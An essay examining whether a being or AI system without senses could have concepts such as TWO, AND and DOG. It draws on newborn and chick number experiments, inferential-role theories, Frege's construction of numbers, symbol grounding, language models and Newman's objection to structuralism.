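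Of the 16 babies, 15 looked longer at the pictures that matched the number of syllables. Another 16 heard and saw 6 or 18 things, and again 15 looked longer at the matching pictures. With 4 and 8, only 11 of 16 babies did, which could easily be chance. The researchers left out 50 other babies, most of whom fussed or fell asleep.

Izard and colleagues made every group of syllables last equally long, so babies could not match total duration with the total coloured area of a picture. They also kept the size and spacing of the objects the same. But 12 syllables in the same time are faster than 4, and 12 objects of the same size contain more colour than 4. A sceptic can still suggest that the babies matched fast sounds with a lot of colour.

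Newborns seem to connect different kinds of quantity. Bonn, Netskou and colleagues tested 48 newborns and found that they associated changes in the number and duration of sounds with changes in the brightness of an object (*The association of brightness with number/duration in human newborns*, 2019). On an empiricist reading, babies may start with a rough sense of more and less and only later learn to separate number from other quantities.

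Aurélie Coubart and colleagues reported a result in 2014 that counts against this reading. Newborns could match sounds and pictures when the numbers were 3 and 9, but not when they were 2 and 6. The larger number is three times the smaller in both cases, so it is hard to see why babies matching only amounts would fail with 2 and 6. Another objection, from Tali Leibovich and colleagues, was that newborns see too poorly to pick out separate objects. Lourenco, Aulet and colleagues (2017) analysed 50 displays made to the specifications of the 2009 experiment and found that the detail was well within what a newborn can see.

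The evidence is still limited. Smyth and Ansari (2020), in *Do infants have a sense of numerosity*, analysed the published results on infants and number as a whole. They found evidence that infants can tell both small and large numbers apart, including across senses, but they judged the evidence for large numbers to be weaker and called for bigger studies. *Neural evidence for an abstract sense of number in humans at birth*, a 2026 preprint, reports that the brains of 21 newborns responded less strongly to pictures when the number of objects matched the number of sounds they had heard. The sample is again small, but measuring brain responses avoids having to judge where a baby is looking.

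Newborns may have an approximate representation of number that applies to both sounds and objects. But even if all these results hold up, newborns do not have the concept FOUR, since they cannot reliably tell 4 from 8. Their precision improves with age. Wang and Feigenson (2020) report that six-month-olds can tell 8 dots from 16, and that by nine or ten months infants can tell apart numbers in a ratio of 2 to 3.

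### Chicks hatched in the dark

Researchers can keep chicks in darkness until an experiment starts, which they cannot do with human babies, and chicks can walk soon after hatching. In *Innate responses to numerousness reveal neural activation in different brain regions*, Lorenzi, Perrino and colleagues (2024) incubated eggs in darkness and tested chicks that had never seen anything. Each chick could walk towards either of two screens, on which patterns of dots appeared for a second at a time. One screen always showed the same number of dots, either 4 or 12, while the other switched between 4 and 12. The size, spacing and total area of the dots varied on both screens, so only number distinguished the screens.

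Earlier work had shown that male chicks are more attracted to novelty than females, so the researchers expected the sexes to make opposite choices. As predicted, over five minutes, 45 females spent more of their time near the unchanging number, and 41 males spent more near the changing one. If the chicks had not noticed number, neither sex should have had a preference. The sexes also differed in which screen they approached first, which makes it less likely that they learned the difference during the test.

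The effects were modest. The result for males was at the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05), and the result for females was not much stronger (p = 0.02). A replication with more chicks would help, especially because the conclusion depends on the two sexes having opposite preferences.

Another recent experiment suggests caution in interpreting such preferences. In *Distinct early-life mechanisms of quantity discrimination in domestic chicks*, Loconsole, Tedaldi and Regolin (2026) gave two groups of 35 day-old chicks a choice between 5 things and 9. Chicks that had lived with seven red balls, and had presumably become attached to them as companions, stayed longer near 9 balls. Chicks that had spent an hour watching even-numbered sets of shapes stayed longer near 5 shapes. The researchers explain the second result without appealing to counting. Nine things can form three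 equal groups but five cannot form equal groups, so the set of five may look lopsided. The researchers did not control strictly for area and similar cues, so even the preference for 9 balls may not have been a response to number.

An empiricist can also accept that the dark-reared chicks responded to number but deny that they have a specialised mechanism for it. In 2021 Gwangsu Kim and colleagues reported that some units in an artificial neural network for vision responded selectively to particular numbers of dots before any training, although nobody had designed them to do so. If a general-purpose visual system can produce such responses without training, chicks might respond to number without learning to, even if evolution gave them no mechanism specifically for it. That would support Buckner's view that the built-in machinery is general, but it would still contradict the view that all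 abstract representations come from experience.

Some evidence from chicks also supports the empiricist side. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* describes three experiments in which researchers raised chicks in chambers where the only object they saw was virtual. Chicks recognised objects that had surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects. So a chick may respond to number at first sight but need the right experience to recognise a shape.

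### Building concepts in

If the chick experiment is sound, a chick represents number before it has seen any group of objects, so it did not abstract the concept NUMBER from what it saw. The chick may have felt its shell and heard other chicks, but the claim that it learned number from those experiences would need evidence, and would explain little about the results with dots that an unlearned ability does not already explain.

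This weakens the link between having a representation and having learned it from one's own experience, but it does not refute the sense-thought thesis, since the chick could sense before it saw any dots. If a chick's genes can lead its brain to develop a representation of number, it is hard to see why an engineer could not build one into a system that had never sensed anything. Fodor's argument does not rule this out either. If every learner has to start with primitive concepts, such a system would be unusual only in lacking senses with which to learn more.

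The unlearned abilities in these experiments, however, are responses to what a creature sees or hears. If a system had a copy of the chick's number mechanism but no eyes or other input, the mechanism would have nothing to work on. Something else in the system would have to use the representation, as Unger's newly created being uses TWO in its arithmetic. Fodor's triggers raise the same problem, because if only sensing could trigger a concept, a system without senses would have the concept but never be able to use it. But a trigger does not supply a concept's content, so it seems that an internal event could in principle trigger the concept instead.

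The other difficulty is that an innate concept may have been learned by the species rather than the individual. In 1941 the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz argued that the knowledge an individual has before experience was acquired through the experience of its species. On this view, chicks can respond to number because their ancestors encountered different numbers of companions and seeds, and those that responded well left more descendants. A defender of the abstraction premise could then say that all concepts come from sensing particulars, if the sensing done by ancestors counts.

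But natural selection differs from abstraction, because no ancestral bird had to compare several groups of seeds and pick out what they had in common. Some birds' brains responded to number, perhaps by accident, and those birds did better than others. The first of them responded to number before selection had favoured it.

The revised premise also no longer supports the conclusion about systems without senses. If it is enough that one's ancestors sensed things, a system could have concepts because its designers, or their ancestors, did. To exclude such a system, one would have to explain why concepts can pass down through genes but not through a design. A being with no ancestors and no designer, such as Unger's, would still lack concepts on this view, but only if a concept needs a history of interaction with the world to be about anything.

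## Concepts fixed by their role in reasoning

Unger's newly created being has no past, so if it has the concept TWO, it has it because of its present state. Philosophers who explain concepts by inferential role think that the being has TWO if it is disposed to reason with the concept in the right way. They can give the same account of AND, NOT and OR, which are very hard to explain as abstractions from experience.

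### The rules for AND

Suppose a woman believes that the kettle is on, and also believes that the window is open. She can infer that the kettle is on and the window is open. If she starts from this longer thought, she can infer either part of it. Logicians call these steps the introduction and elimination rules for AND:

- Introduction: from p and q, taken separately, infer "p AND q".
- Elimination: from "p AND q", infer p. From "p AND q", infer q.

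Many philosophers think these rules are all there is to the logical concept AND. Restall (2007) explains in *Proof Theory and Meaning* that this view is attractive because the rules describe how people use the concept, so nobody has to find a thing that "and" stands for.

Christopher Peacocke turned the rules into a possession condition, a statement of what a thinker must be like to have the concept. Ludwig (1994), in *Blueprint for a Science of Mind*, sets it out. AND is the concept C for which a thinker must find the three inferences "primitively compelling", and must do so because of their form. An inference is primitively compelling for her if:

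1. she finds it compelling;
2. she does not find it compelling because she worked it out from other premises or principles; and
3. she does not need to treat its correctness as depending on anything else in order to have the concept.

The requirement about form excludes someone who accepts the inference about the kettle and the window but sees no reason to accept an inference of the same form about cats and dogs.

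Peacocke also has to explain how the condition determines when "p AND q" is true. He proposes that AND stands for whatever makes the three inferences always lead from truths to truths. If p or q is false, "p AND q" must be false, or else elimination would lead from a truth to a falsehood. If both are true, "p AND q" must be true, or else introduction would lead from truths to a falsehood. This covers every case, so the inferences fix the whole truth table.

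The condition does not mention the senses. Whether a machine could meet it depends on what it is to find an inference compelling, and Ludwig points out that Peacocke's definition explains only the word "primitively". If finding an inference compelling means feeling that it is obvious, a thinker needs some kind of experience, though not necessarily sight or hearing. If it means being ready to draw the inference, a short program that rearranges formulas might meet the condition. *Posséder un concept selon Peacocke* (2001) argues that Peacocke's account is circular and questions whether primitively compelling inferences are psychologically real even in people.

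Part of Peacocke's condition for having the concept RED is that the thinker is disposed, in certain circumstances, to believe of something she perceives that it is red. A thinker without senses could therefore meet his condition for AND but not his condition for RED. Chalmers similarly thinks that the contents of human logical and mathematical concepts come largely from their role inside the thinker's mind, while the contents of human colour concepts come largely from experience.

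### Tonk

In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior made up a word to show that rules alone cannot give a word a meaning. "Tonk" has an introduction rule like one of those for OR, which lets us infer "p or q" from p. Its elimination rule is one of the rules for AND. So we can reason as follows:

1. Grass is green.
2. So grass is green tonk the moon is made of cheese (introduction).
3. So the moon is made of cheese (elimination).

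Anyone who accepts both rules can prove anything from anything. If every set of rules defined a concept whose rules were valid, everyone would be entitled to believe everything.

J. T. Stevenson replied that "tonk" has no possible truth table. When p is true and q is false, the introduction rule requires "p tonk q" to be true and the elimination rule requires it to be false. That is correct, but Restall thinks relying on it gives up the original idea, because truth tables rather than rules would then determine which concepts there are.

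Nuel Belnap's reply, published in 1962, relies only on inference. He argued that people already accept some inferences and reject others before they define a new logical word, so the word's rules should allow new inferences only if those inferences contain the word. Logicians call this requirement conservative extension. "Tonk" fails it because its rules allow "Grass is green, so the moon is made of cheese," an inference that does not contain "tonk" and was not provable before.

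Belnap also wanted rules to single out one concept. He invented "plonk", whose only rule is that we may infer "A plonk B" from B. This rule is harmless, but it also holds for OR and for the logician's IF, so it does not define anything. The rules for AND do single out one concept. Suppose someone introduces another word, "&", with the same rules. From "A & B" we can infer A and infer B, and from these infer "A AND B". We can infer "A & B" from "A AND B" in the same way, so the two words play the same role in deduction.

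Even AND passes the test of conservative extension only against a suitable background. Restall describes people who care about relevance and so will not infer q from the premises p and q, because p is not needed. The rules for AND let them do so anyway, by joining p to q and then dropping p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sentence Connectives in Formal Logic* also notes problems with treating conservative extension as enough to show that a connective exists. A few philosophers think the whole reaction to Prior was mistaken. *Talking with Tonkers* argues that "tonk" does not refute even the view that any collection of rules can determine a meaning.

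If Belnap is right, a system can acquire a concept by following rules only if those rules fit the rest of its reasoning. A system without senses could pass or fail this test. But it would need some initial inferences that it could not have introduced by Belnap's method, so its designers or its innate structure would have to supply them.

### Building numbers from identity

Frege thought that abstraction from cats could not explain the concept TWO, and his own account starts from pairing. A waiter who puts one knife beside each plate knows that there are as many knives as plates, even if he has not counted either. The general claim is now called Hume's principle, after a remark in Hume's *Treatise*:

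The number of Fs equals the number of Gs exactly when the Fs and the Gs can be paired one to one.

This might look circular because it contains the word "one". But "paired one to one" means that some relation links every F to a G and every G to an F, and that whenever it links an F to this G and to that G, this G and that G are identical, and likewise in the other direction. This explanation uses only logical concepts such as EVERY, SOME and IDENTICAL. With it, Frege could define the numbers in order:

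- 0 is the number of things that are not identical with themselves. Everything is identical with itself, so there are no such things.
- 1 is the number of things identical with 0. Only 0 is identical with 0.
- 2 is the number of things identical with 0 or 1.
- 3 is the number of things identical with 0, 1 or 2, and so on.

Hume's principle also shows that these numbers are different. If 0 were the same number as 1, we could pair the things identical to 0 one-to-one with the things not identical to themselves. But 0 would then have no partner, because everything is identical to itself. And 2 is not 1, because 0 and 1 are different and so cannot be paired one-to-one with 0 alone.

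The thinker who follows this construction uses NOT, OR, IDENTICAL, and the ideas of pairing and of the number of things of some kind. She never needs an apple, a sound or a mental picture, because the only things she counts are numbers she has already defined. She could still apply the results to things in the world. If she learned that Mars's only moons are Phobos and Deimos, she could pair them with 0 and 1 and conclude that Mars has two moons.

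The construction covers much more than the number 3. In second-order logic, which lets us generalise about properties and relations as well as individuals, Hume's principle implies the basic laws of arithmetic, including the law that every number has a next number. The philosopher Crispin Wright drew attention to this result in 1983, and it is now called Frege's theorem.

Children plainly do not learn numbers in this way, and Frege was not trying to describe how they do. His construction bears on the abstraction premise because a being that had sensed nothing could use it to think about numbers, provided it already had the logical concepts and could think of the number of Fs.

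### Is Hume's principle a truth of logic?

Frege was not satisfied with Hume's principle because it cannot settle whether the number 2 is Julius Caesar. It settles only whether the number of Fs is the number of Gs, and Caesar is not presented as the number of anything. So Frege defined numbers as extensions, which are roughly classes, and added a law about when two extensions are the same. In 1902 Bertrand Russell showed that this law leads to a contradiction. It allows a class of all classes that are not members of themselves, and that class would be a member of itself if and only if it were not.

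Wright, and later Bob Hale, proposed going back to Hume's principle, which does not depend on Frege's faulty law. They regard it as an explanation of what "number" means, much like a definition. George Boolos objected that it implies that infinitely many things exist, but logic is not supposed to settle how many things there are. He also pointed out that other principles of the same form are unacceptable. Frege's law is inconsistent, and some consistent principles conflict with Hume's principle because they could be true only if the world were finite.

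Boolos's objection resembles Belnap's complaint about "tonk". The sentence "There are at least a hundred things" does not contain the word "number" and cannot be proved in ordinary logic, but it follows from Hume's principle. So the principle is not a conservative extension in the strict sense. The principle's defenders prefer a weaker test, which allows a new principle to introduce new objects as long as it has no new consequences for the old ones.

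I do not think this dispute has to be settled here, someone interested only in possession might say, and that would be reasonable.

A thinker can have a concept even if the principle they use to reason with it is not a truth of logic, or is not true at all. Eighteenth-century chemists had the concept PHLOGISTON and reasoned with it, although there is no phlogiston. If there turned out to be no numbers, a being that reasoned by Hume's principle could still have been thinking about them as the chemists thought about phlogiston. Peacocke would need to say more about such cases, because his conditions for having a concept involve correct inferences.

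Another objection starts from Frege's view that numbers are objects. If the number 2 is an individual thing, as Polaris is, it looks like a particular, so the thinker who counts 0 and 1 has in a sense relied on particulars. But the abstraction premise requires her to have sensed the particulars, and to have met them first and then noticed what they share, and she has done neither with numbers.

She can also avoid treating numbers as objects. "There are exactly two Fs" means that something is F, something else is F, and every F is one or the other. This uses only logical concepts, and someone can understand it without believing that the number 2 exists. It gives her a concept of there being two of something, but this is less than Frege wanted, because she cannot yet say that 2 is even.

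### Kant on empty concepts

Unlike Frege, Kant thought arithmetic needed something like apples to count, but he agreed that some concepts do not come from experience. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he lists twelve such concepts, the categories, which include CAUSE and SUBSTANCE. He contrasts looking at a house with watching a ship drift downstream. A person can look at the roof and the door in either order, but she has to see the ship upstream before she sees it lower down. Her perceptions follow one another in both cases, but to take the ship as moving, she must treat their order as fixed by a rule, and Kant thinks this already involves CAUSE. She therefore could not have acquired CAUSE by comparing events she had observed, since she needed it to observe them as events.

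Yet Kant also wrote the line Chalmers quotes, "Thoughts without content are empty". The content has to come from intuition, Kant's term for a representation that presents an individual thing directly. Humans get intuitions only through sensibility, the capacity to be affected by things. Kant thinks sensibility also has its own form, space and time, which we can represent without relying on any particular sensation.

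Kant seems to call a concept "empty" when a thinker has it but cannot use it to know any object, or even to know that it could apply to anything. He distinguishes thinking of an object from knowing it, and he says that a person can think whatever she likes as long as she does not contradict herself. He himself thinks about God, whom no human intuition could present. Without intuition, SUBSTANCE is reduced to the thought of something that is always a subject and never a predicate, and Kant says he can make nothing of this. Some passages are harsher and deny that concepts without intuition have any sense or significance. But if he meant that literally, it is hard to see how he could have had thoughts about God.

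Kant's arithmetical example is 7 + 5 = 12. He held that thinking of the sum of seven and five is not yet thinking of twelve. To reach twelve, he said, we have to turn to an intuition, such as five fingers or points, and add the units to seven one by one. Frege accepted something like this for geometry but rejected it for arithmetic. He asked whether anyone has an intuition of 135,664 fingers, and pointed out that nobody simply sees that 135,664 + 37,863 = 173,527.

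A Kantian can answer that we understand large sums through the rule of adding one unit after another, which we grasp from small cases. She can also use Boolos's objection that if Hume's principle guarantees infinitely many objects, it goes beyond logic. In that case, Frege has not shown that the principle does not depend on intuition.

Even if Kant is right about arithmetic, adding units in succession seems to require time rather than sight or touch. A being aware only of its own successive thoughts might therefore have what it needs for arithmetic. However, Kant would call that awareness "inner sense", and he argues elsewhere that we can order our own states in time only because we perceive lasting things outside us. He also limits his claims about sensibility to beings like us, since he allows that another kind of mind might have intuitions that do not depend on being affected by things.

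### Which inferences make DOG?

Few concepts have inference rules as clear as those for AND. In his review *Unpacking a dog*, Fodor asks which inferences someone must be ready to make to have the concept DOG. The inference "it's a dog, so it's a dog" doesn't distinguish DOG from other concepts, because every concept allows one like it. Someone with DOG can normally infer that a dog bath is a bath for dogs, but she could have DOG without having thought of dog baths. Even "it's a dog, so it's an animal" may not be required. Following Hilary Putnam, Fodor argues that if dogs turned out to be Martian robots, a person could fully grasp DOG and reject that inference.

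Peacocke distinguishes concepts by asking whether swapping them could turn an uninformative thought into an informative one. Fodor replies with the case of Jones, who did not know that "inflammable" means the same as "flammable". Jones would have found this informative, even though the two words express one concept. Peacocke could say that Jones did not fully understand one of the words. Fodor thinks this reply depends on already knowing which words are synonyms, which is close to what the test was meant to explain.

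His own view is that having DOG is being able to think about dogs, and that no particular inference is essential to it. He therefore needs an account of what makes a thought be about dogs. But his objection is serious. If a theorist counts every inference, a vet and a toddler would not share the concept, because they draw very different conclusions from "that's a dog". A theorist who counts only some inferences has to say why those ones matter. The objection is weaker against an inferential account of AND, because three inferences determine the truth table and the rest plausibly follow from them.

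### From perception to speech, and from speech to action

In the 1950s, Sellars proposed that empirical concepts depend on perception and action as well as on inferences between thoughts. He compared using a language to playing a game with three kinds of move. A driver sees a traffic light and says "The light is red", which takes her from perception into language. She infers that she should stop, which is a move within language. Then she decides "I'll stop now" and brakes, which takes her from language into action. On this account, the concept RED depends on all three kinds of move, while AND depends only on moves within language.

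Robert Brandom developed the account in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He denies that a parrot that squawks "red" whenever it sees something red has the concept, because the squawk has no role in reasoning for the parrot. A person who reports that something is red commits herself to other claims, such as that it is coloured, and rules out the claim that it is green all over. Other people can ask her for reasons, and can use her report as a reason themselves.

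People can start using an empirical concept before anyone applies it directly from perception. Astronomers reasoned about Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before they identified it through a telescope in 1846. They already had the concept of a planet beyond Uranus, and later learned to report that planet by looking. Brandom treats the difference between theoretical and observable things as a difference in how people come to make claims about them, rather than in what kind of things they are.

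If having a concept requires each speaker to be able to move from perception to judgments that use it, and from those judgments to action, then a thinker without senses lacks RED, and probably DOG as well. But this requirement seems too strong for many concepts, and it may be enough that some people in the speaker's community can do these things. Most people who have the concept NEPTUNE have never picked out the planet in a telescope and would not know how to, so they rely on astronomers.

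If the community's abilities are enough, a speaker who cannot see colours could use RED by drawing the right inferences and accepting correction from people who can. The concept would still depend on somebody's senses. A solitary system could not rely on other people's perception in this way, though it might have AND and TWO, which do not require perception. Brandom rejects the general claim that inferences within language are enough for conceptual content, so his theory gives little support to the view that a solitary system could have RED.

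To borrow concepts from a community, a system has to take part in giving and asking for reasons, which on Brandom's account involves taking on commitments and being answerable for them. A parrot does not meet this requirement, even though it can see well.

### Roles learned from text

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that language models probably already have an important part of what gives human concepts their meaning. They use "conceptual role" to cover any relations among a system's internal states, not only inferences.

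One of Piantadosi and Hill's examples is the concept POSTAGE STAMP. A stamp could be made of glass, be too small to see, or exist only online. They conclude that the things a word refers to cannot determine the concept, because nobody has considered all the possible stamps. They think POSTAGE STAMP depends instead on its connections with PAYMENT, LETTER and DELIVERY. When credit cards changed what could count as payment, people knew at once that they could use them to buy stamps.

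They also explain how a network could come to have a logical concept without starting with one. A symbol means AND, they say, only if it combines with symbols for TRUE and FALSE in the right way. Logicians have a technique called Church encoding for producing such behaviour out of other materials. A standard version works like this:

1. Let TRUE be an operation that takes two things and returns the one on the left.
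2. Let FALSE be an operation that takes two things and returns the one on the right.
3. To work out "p AND q", apply p to the pair consisting of q and FALSE.
4. If p is TRUE, the result is q, so the whole is TRUE just when q is. If p is FALSE, the result is FALSE.

Each of these operations only picks something from a pair, so none is about logic alone, but together they behave exactly like AND. Piantadosi argued in 2021 that a learner could acquire logic, numbers and quantifiers by finding encodings of this kind. If so, Fodor was wrong to think that a learner must already have such concepts to acquire them, though the learner must still be able to search for operations that fit.

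Piantadosi and Hill argue that text may contain enough information for a model to learn how concepts are related, because people's concepts produced the text. An astronomer can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity causes them, and a model might similarly work out these relations from sentences that people wrote while using the concepts. This is a reason to think a model could do so, but whether a given model has done so is an empirical question. Piantadosi and Hill insist that nobody can answer it just by looking at the model's training data or design.

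Their evidence is that models succeed at tasks that require knowing how concepts are related, and that similarities among a model's internal representations often match human judgements. Success at a task is indirect evidence, since a system might get the right answers through relations unlike ours. Similarity also doesn't establish that one concept can be inferred from another. DOG and CAT may lie close together in a model's representations, but "this is a dog" does not imply "this is a cat". To show that a model has AND, researchers would have to find internal states that combine as AND requires, and show that the model's answers depend on them.

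Piantadosi and Hill do not claim that language models have concepts exactly like ours. They list weaknesses in the models of the time, including in abstract reasoning, and say that perception and action like our own may lead to the richest understanding. They compare this with learning that water is H2O, which added to the concept WATER but did not make a meaningless concept meaningful. This is plausible, but it makes having a concept a matter of degree and leaves open Fodor's question of how many of the right relations a state needs before it is a poor version of DOG rather than no concept of dogs.

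Even if the model's inferences were good enough and human writers supplied the connection with perception, someone who accepts Brandom's theory would still ask whether the model is committed to what it writes. Finding the right relations among its internal states would not answer that question.

### A prover that starts from axioms

A language model learns from sentences that people with senses wrote. Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, built a system called MINIMO that did not have this help. They gave it only the axioms of a subject, written in a formal language, and tested it on propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory (the study of operations that can be combined and undone). It trains itself by repeating a cycle:

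1. A language model generates a conjecture, under constraints that allow only well-formed statements.
2. The system searches for a proof by trying sequences of formal steps.
3. It learns from the search. If it fails to prove the conjecture but proves something else on the way, it treats that result as though it had been the goal. Poesia and colleagues call this hindsight relabelling, and it lets the system learn from failures too.
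4. It aims its next conjectures at statements that are hard for it but that it can still prove. As it gets better at proving, it has to find harder ones.

In all three subjects, MINIMO got better at finding true, challenging conjectures and at proving them. So a system can learn to reason with symbols for logical and arithmetical concepts without seeing an object or reading a human proof. Some later systems are less clear examples. The one Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma reported in 2025 also alternates between conjecturing and proving, but it starts from a model already trained on human text.

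MINIMO is a better test of the abstraction premise than a language model, but it does not straightforwardly meet Peacocke's condition. Its formal system accepts only valid steps, so its proofs would be valid even if its network had no grasp of why. The network learns which permitted step to try. One could count the network and the formal rules together as a single thinker that makes the right inferences, but whether it finds them compelling is as unclear as it is for any other program.

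People also chose the axioms, but concept nativists think that people get part of their own starting point from evolution. A more important limitation is how little MINIMO does with numbers. On Frege's account, numbers serve from the start to answer the question "how many?", because under Hume's principle two collections have the same number exactly when their members can be paired one to one. A system can prove that 2 + 2 = 4 from axioms about zero and the next number without being able to count its own proofs. Russell pointed out that the usual axioms are just as true if "0" stands for 100 and the series continues from there. If having the concept TWO requires being able to think that there are two of something, proving theorems from those axioms is not enough. The system would also have to use numbers to count, and one can count proofs as well as apples.

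MINIMO's choice of conjectures also differs from a mathematician's. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) points out that rewarding a system whenever it reaches a new state works for exploring a maze but not for mathematics, where only some new results are interesting. MINIMO looks for difficult conjectures, not just new ones, but a difficult theorem can still be dull. Poor mathematical taste is not evidence that MINIMO lacks the concepts AND and TWO, because a student who has no idea which theorems are worth proving can still have them.

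## How a concept comes to be about something

Russell's remark that the axioms of arithmetic are just as true if "0" stands for 100 applies beyond arithmetic. Even if a system makes every inference that goes with a symbol, those inferences may not settle what the symbol is about. Fodor's view of DOG also needs an account of why a thought is about dogs rather than foxes, or about anything at all. Many people believe any such account must mention the senses.

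### A dictionary and an octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone who knows no language trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every word she looks up is defined in unfamiliar characters, and looking those up leads only to more. As *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) explains, she will eventually come full circle without having learned what any word means. Harnad's "symbol grounding problem" is the question of how symbols can have meaning for the system that uses them. If they have none for the system, their meaning is, in a phrase that *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes, "just parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

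Harnad's solution was to connect some symbols to the senses. A learner would store analog copies of what her senses receive from horses, and extract the features that distinguish horses from other things. She would do the same for stripes. If someone then told her that a zebra is a horse with stripes, she could recognise the first zebra she met.

Harnad now calls the way she learned HORSE direct grounding and the way she learned ZEBRA indirect grounding. Harnad (2025) writes in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* that direct grounding takes trial and error. The learner has to act on things and find out whether she did the right thing with the right kind of thing. But she may need to learn few words this way, since studies of dictionaries suggest that someone who knew about 1,000 well-chosen words could, in principle, learn all the others from definitions. Harnad can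 therefore accept that people learn PURGATORY from books.

A language model trained only on text has no such starting set, so Harnad thinks it cannot use definitions either. In his view it is "cheating", because it finds patterns in an enormous record of what people with grounded words have written. *Language writ large* (Harnad, 2025) suggests that some of its apparent coherence comes from constraints inherent in human language at scale. Harnad accepts that a person can learn ZEBRA from a language model, as she can from a dictionary, because only the learner's words have to be grounded.

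The dictionary case shows that nobody can learn every meaning from definitions, but not that the rest must come from the senses. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* says only that the other source is "probably" sensory and motor experience. The meaning of AND, for example, might come from rules of inference. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, also doubt that Harnad's solution solves his problem. Connecting the word "horse" to a stored sensory pattern connects one representation to another, and we still need to know what makes the pattern about horses. If the pattern is about horses because horses caused it, then perhaps a word could be about horses because horses caused people to use it, with no sensory pattern in between.

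Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, make a related argument about an octopus. Two English speakers live on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it becomes very good at predicting what each islander will reply. Then it cuts the cable and answers one of them itself. Bender and Koller think it would manage small talk but fail when the islander wanted help with something new, such as building a coconut catapult.

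Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate with them. They argue that nobody could reconstruct those intentions from the words alone, which are all the octopus has had access to. They therefore disagree with Harnad about what the octopus lacks. Harnad would want it to handle coconuts, while Bender and Koller would want it to have evidence of what the islanders are trying to tell each other, which handling coconuts would not by itself provide.

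Their prediction about the catapult now looks wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often give plausible answers to questions of this kind, and that a superintelligent octopus should do better still. They retell the story so that the octopus doesn't fail any test and the islanders may never notice the change. The question is then whether the octopus's messages mean anything apart from what the islanders read into them.

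### Three things in an order

The octopus has learned how the word "coconut" is related to "tree", "milk" and "fall". Perhaps the word is about coconuts because its relations to other words match the relations of coconuts to other things, such as trees, milk and falling. This would extend the idea of conceptual role from reasoning to reference.

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman showed that such matches are too easy to find. He was criticising Bertrand Russell, who had claimed a year earlier that science tells us the structure of the physical world but little else about it. Newman's argument works for any structure, but three objects are enough to show it:

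1. A structure consists of some things and a relation among them. Take the set D = {1, 2, 3} and the relation R, "is less than". R holds of the pairs (1, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 3).
2. Let A be any set with as many members as D, such as a teapot, the city of Dublin and the moon. Pair the members off with a function f, so that f(1) is the teapot, f(2) is Dublin and f(3) is the moon.
3. Define a relation S on A by saying that S holds between f(x) and f(y) exactly when R holds between x and y. S then holds of (teapot, Dublin), (teapot, moon) and (Dublin, moon).
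4. S puts the three objects in an order, just as R does with the numbers. So A with S has the same structure as D with R.

There are six ways to pair the objects with the numbers, and each gives a different relation that has the required structure. If A had a thousand members, S could order just three of them. So the claim "some relation puts some things in the order first, second, third" is true of every collection with at least three members and false of every smaller one, and we can learn nothing from it except how many things there are. The same is true of any description, however complicated, if all we know from it is that *some* relation has a certain structure. Russell admitted in a letter to Newman that the criticism was right.

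A description can leave out a lot without running into this problem. *Symmetries and Paraparticles as a Motivation for Structuralism* (2010) explains how the philosopher Rudolf Carnap replaced names with variables to get what he called a structure description. "Tom is taller than Mary" becomes "something is taller than something". The new sentence no longer identifies Tom or Mary, but it is still about height. Newman's objection applies once we also replace "is taller than" with "stands in some relation to".

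The result may be harmless in mathematics. *Structure and Categoricity* (2015) discusses the sceptical worry that nothing makes "27" refer to 27 rather than to another object in a matching position. Some philosophers reply that a number is only a position in a structure, so there is nothing more for "27" to refer to. This reply doesn't work for "coconut", because coconuts are physical objects and not just positions in a structure.

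The obvious reply to Newman is that S is not a real connection between teapots and cities, and we should count only relations such as causation. This rules out most of the unwanted matches. But a thinker who describes the world as a set of things that cause one another needs the concept CAUSE, and something has to make that concept about causation. In the late 1970s Hilary Putnam argued that adding "the relation must be causal" to a theory only adds another sentence that we could reinterpret. David Lewis answered that the causal connection has to exist, but the thinker doesn't have to describe it. If Lewis is right, what a concept is about depends partly on something outside the thinker's description of the world.

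### Four hues on a circle

Newman could choose any relation he liked, but structure is far more informative when the relation is fixed in advance. Suppose that red, yellow, green and blue lie 90 degrees apart on a circle, and we want to match them to four unlabelled points with the same spacing, preserving all the distances. Red can go to any of the four points. Yellow must then go to one of the two points next to it, which leaves only one place each for green and blue. That makes 4 × 2 = 8 matches, out of 24 possible assignments.

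If the hues are moved so that the gaps between them are 40, 70, 100 and 150 degrees, the six distances between pairs of hues, measured the short way round, are 40, 70, 100, 110, 150 and 170 degrees. These are all different, so each pair of hues can match only one pair of points, which leaves only one way to match the hues to the points. Unequal gaps don't always rule out a second match. With gaps of 60, 80, 60 and 160 degrees, in that order, there is still a second match because flipping the circle over swaps the two 60-degree gaps.

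If the points are hues, the relations among them can determine which one corresponds to red. But those relations can't determine that the points are hues, because four bus stops on a circular road could have the same spacing.

Real systems have many more than four points. A language model can turn a sentence into an embedding, a long list of numbers that locates the sentence in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. Two models trained separately use the numbers differently, so nobody can compare their embeddings directly. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to translate embeddings from one model's space to another's without any example of the same text in both.

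Jha and colleagues called their method vec2vec. It starts with one model's embeddings of some texts and another model's embeddings of different texts. It then trains a translator to produce embeddings that are hard to tell apart from the second model's own, to recover the originals when translating back, and to keep texts that were close together in the first space close together in the second. They tested the results by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. For the best pairs of models, the translations had similarities of up to 0.92 with the embeddings that the second model would have produced. The method could also match more than 8,000 shuffled embeddings to their counterparts without a mistake.

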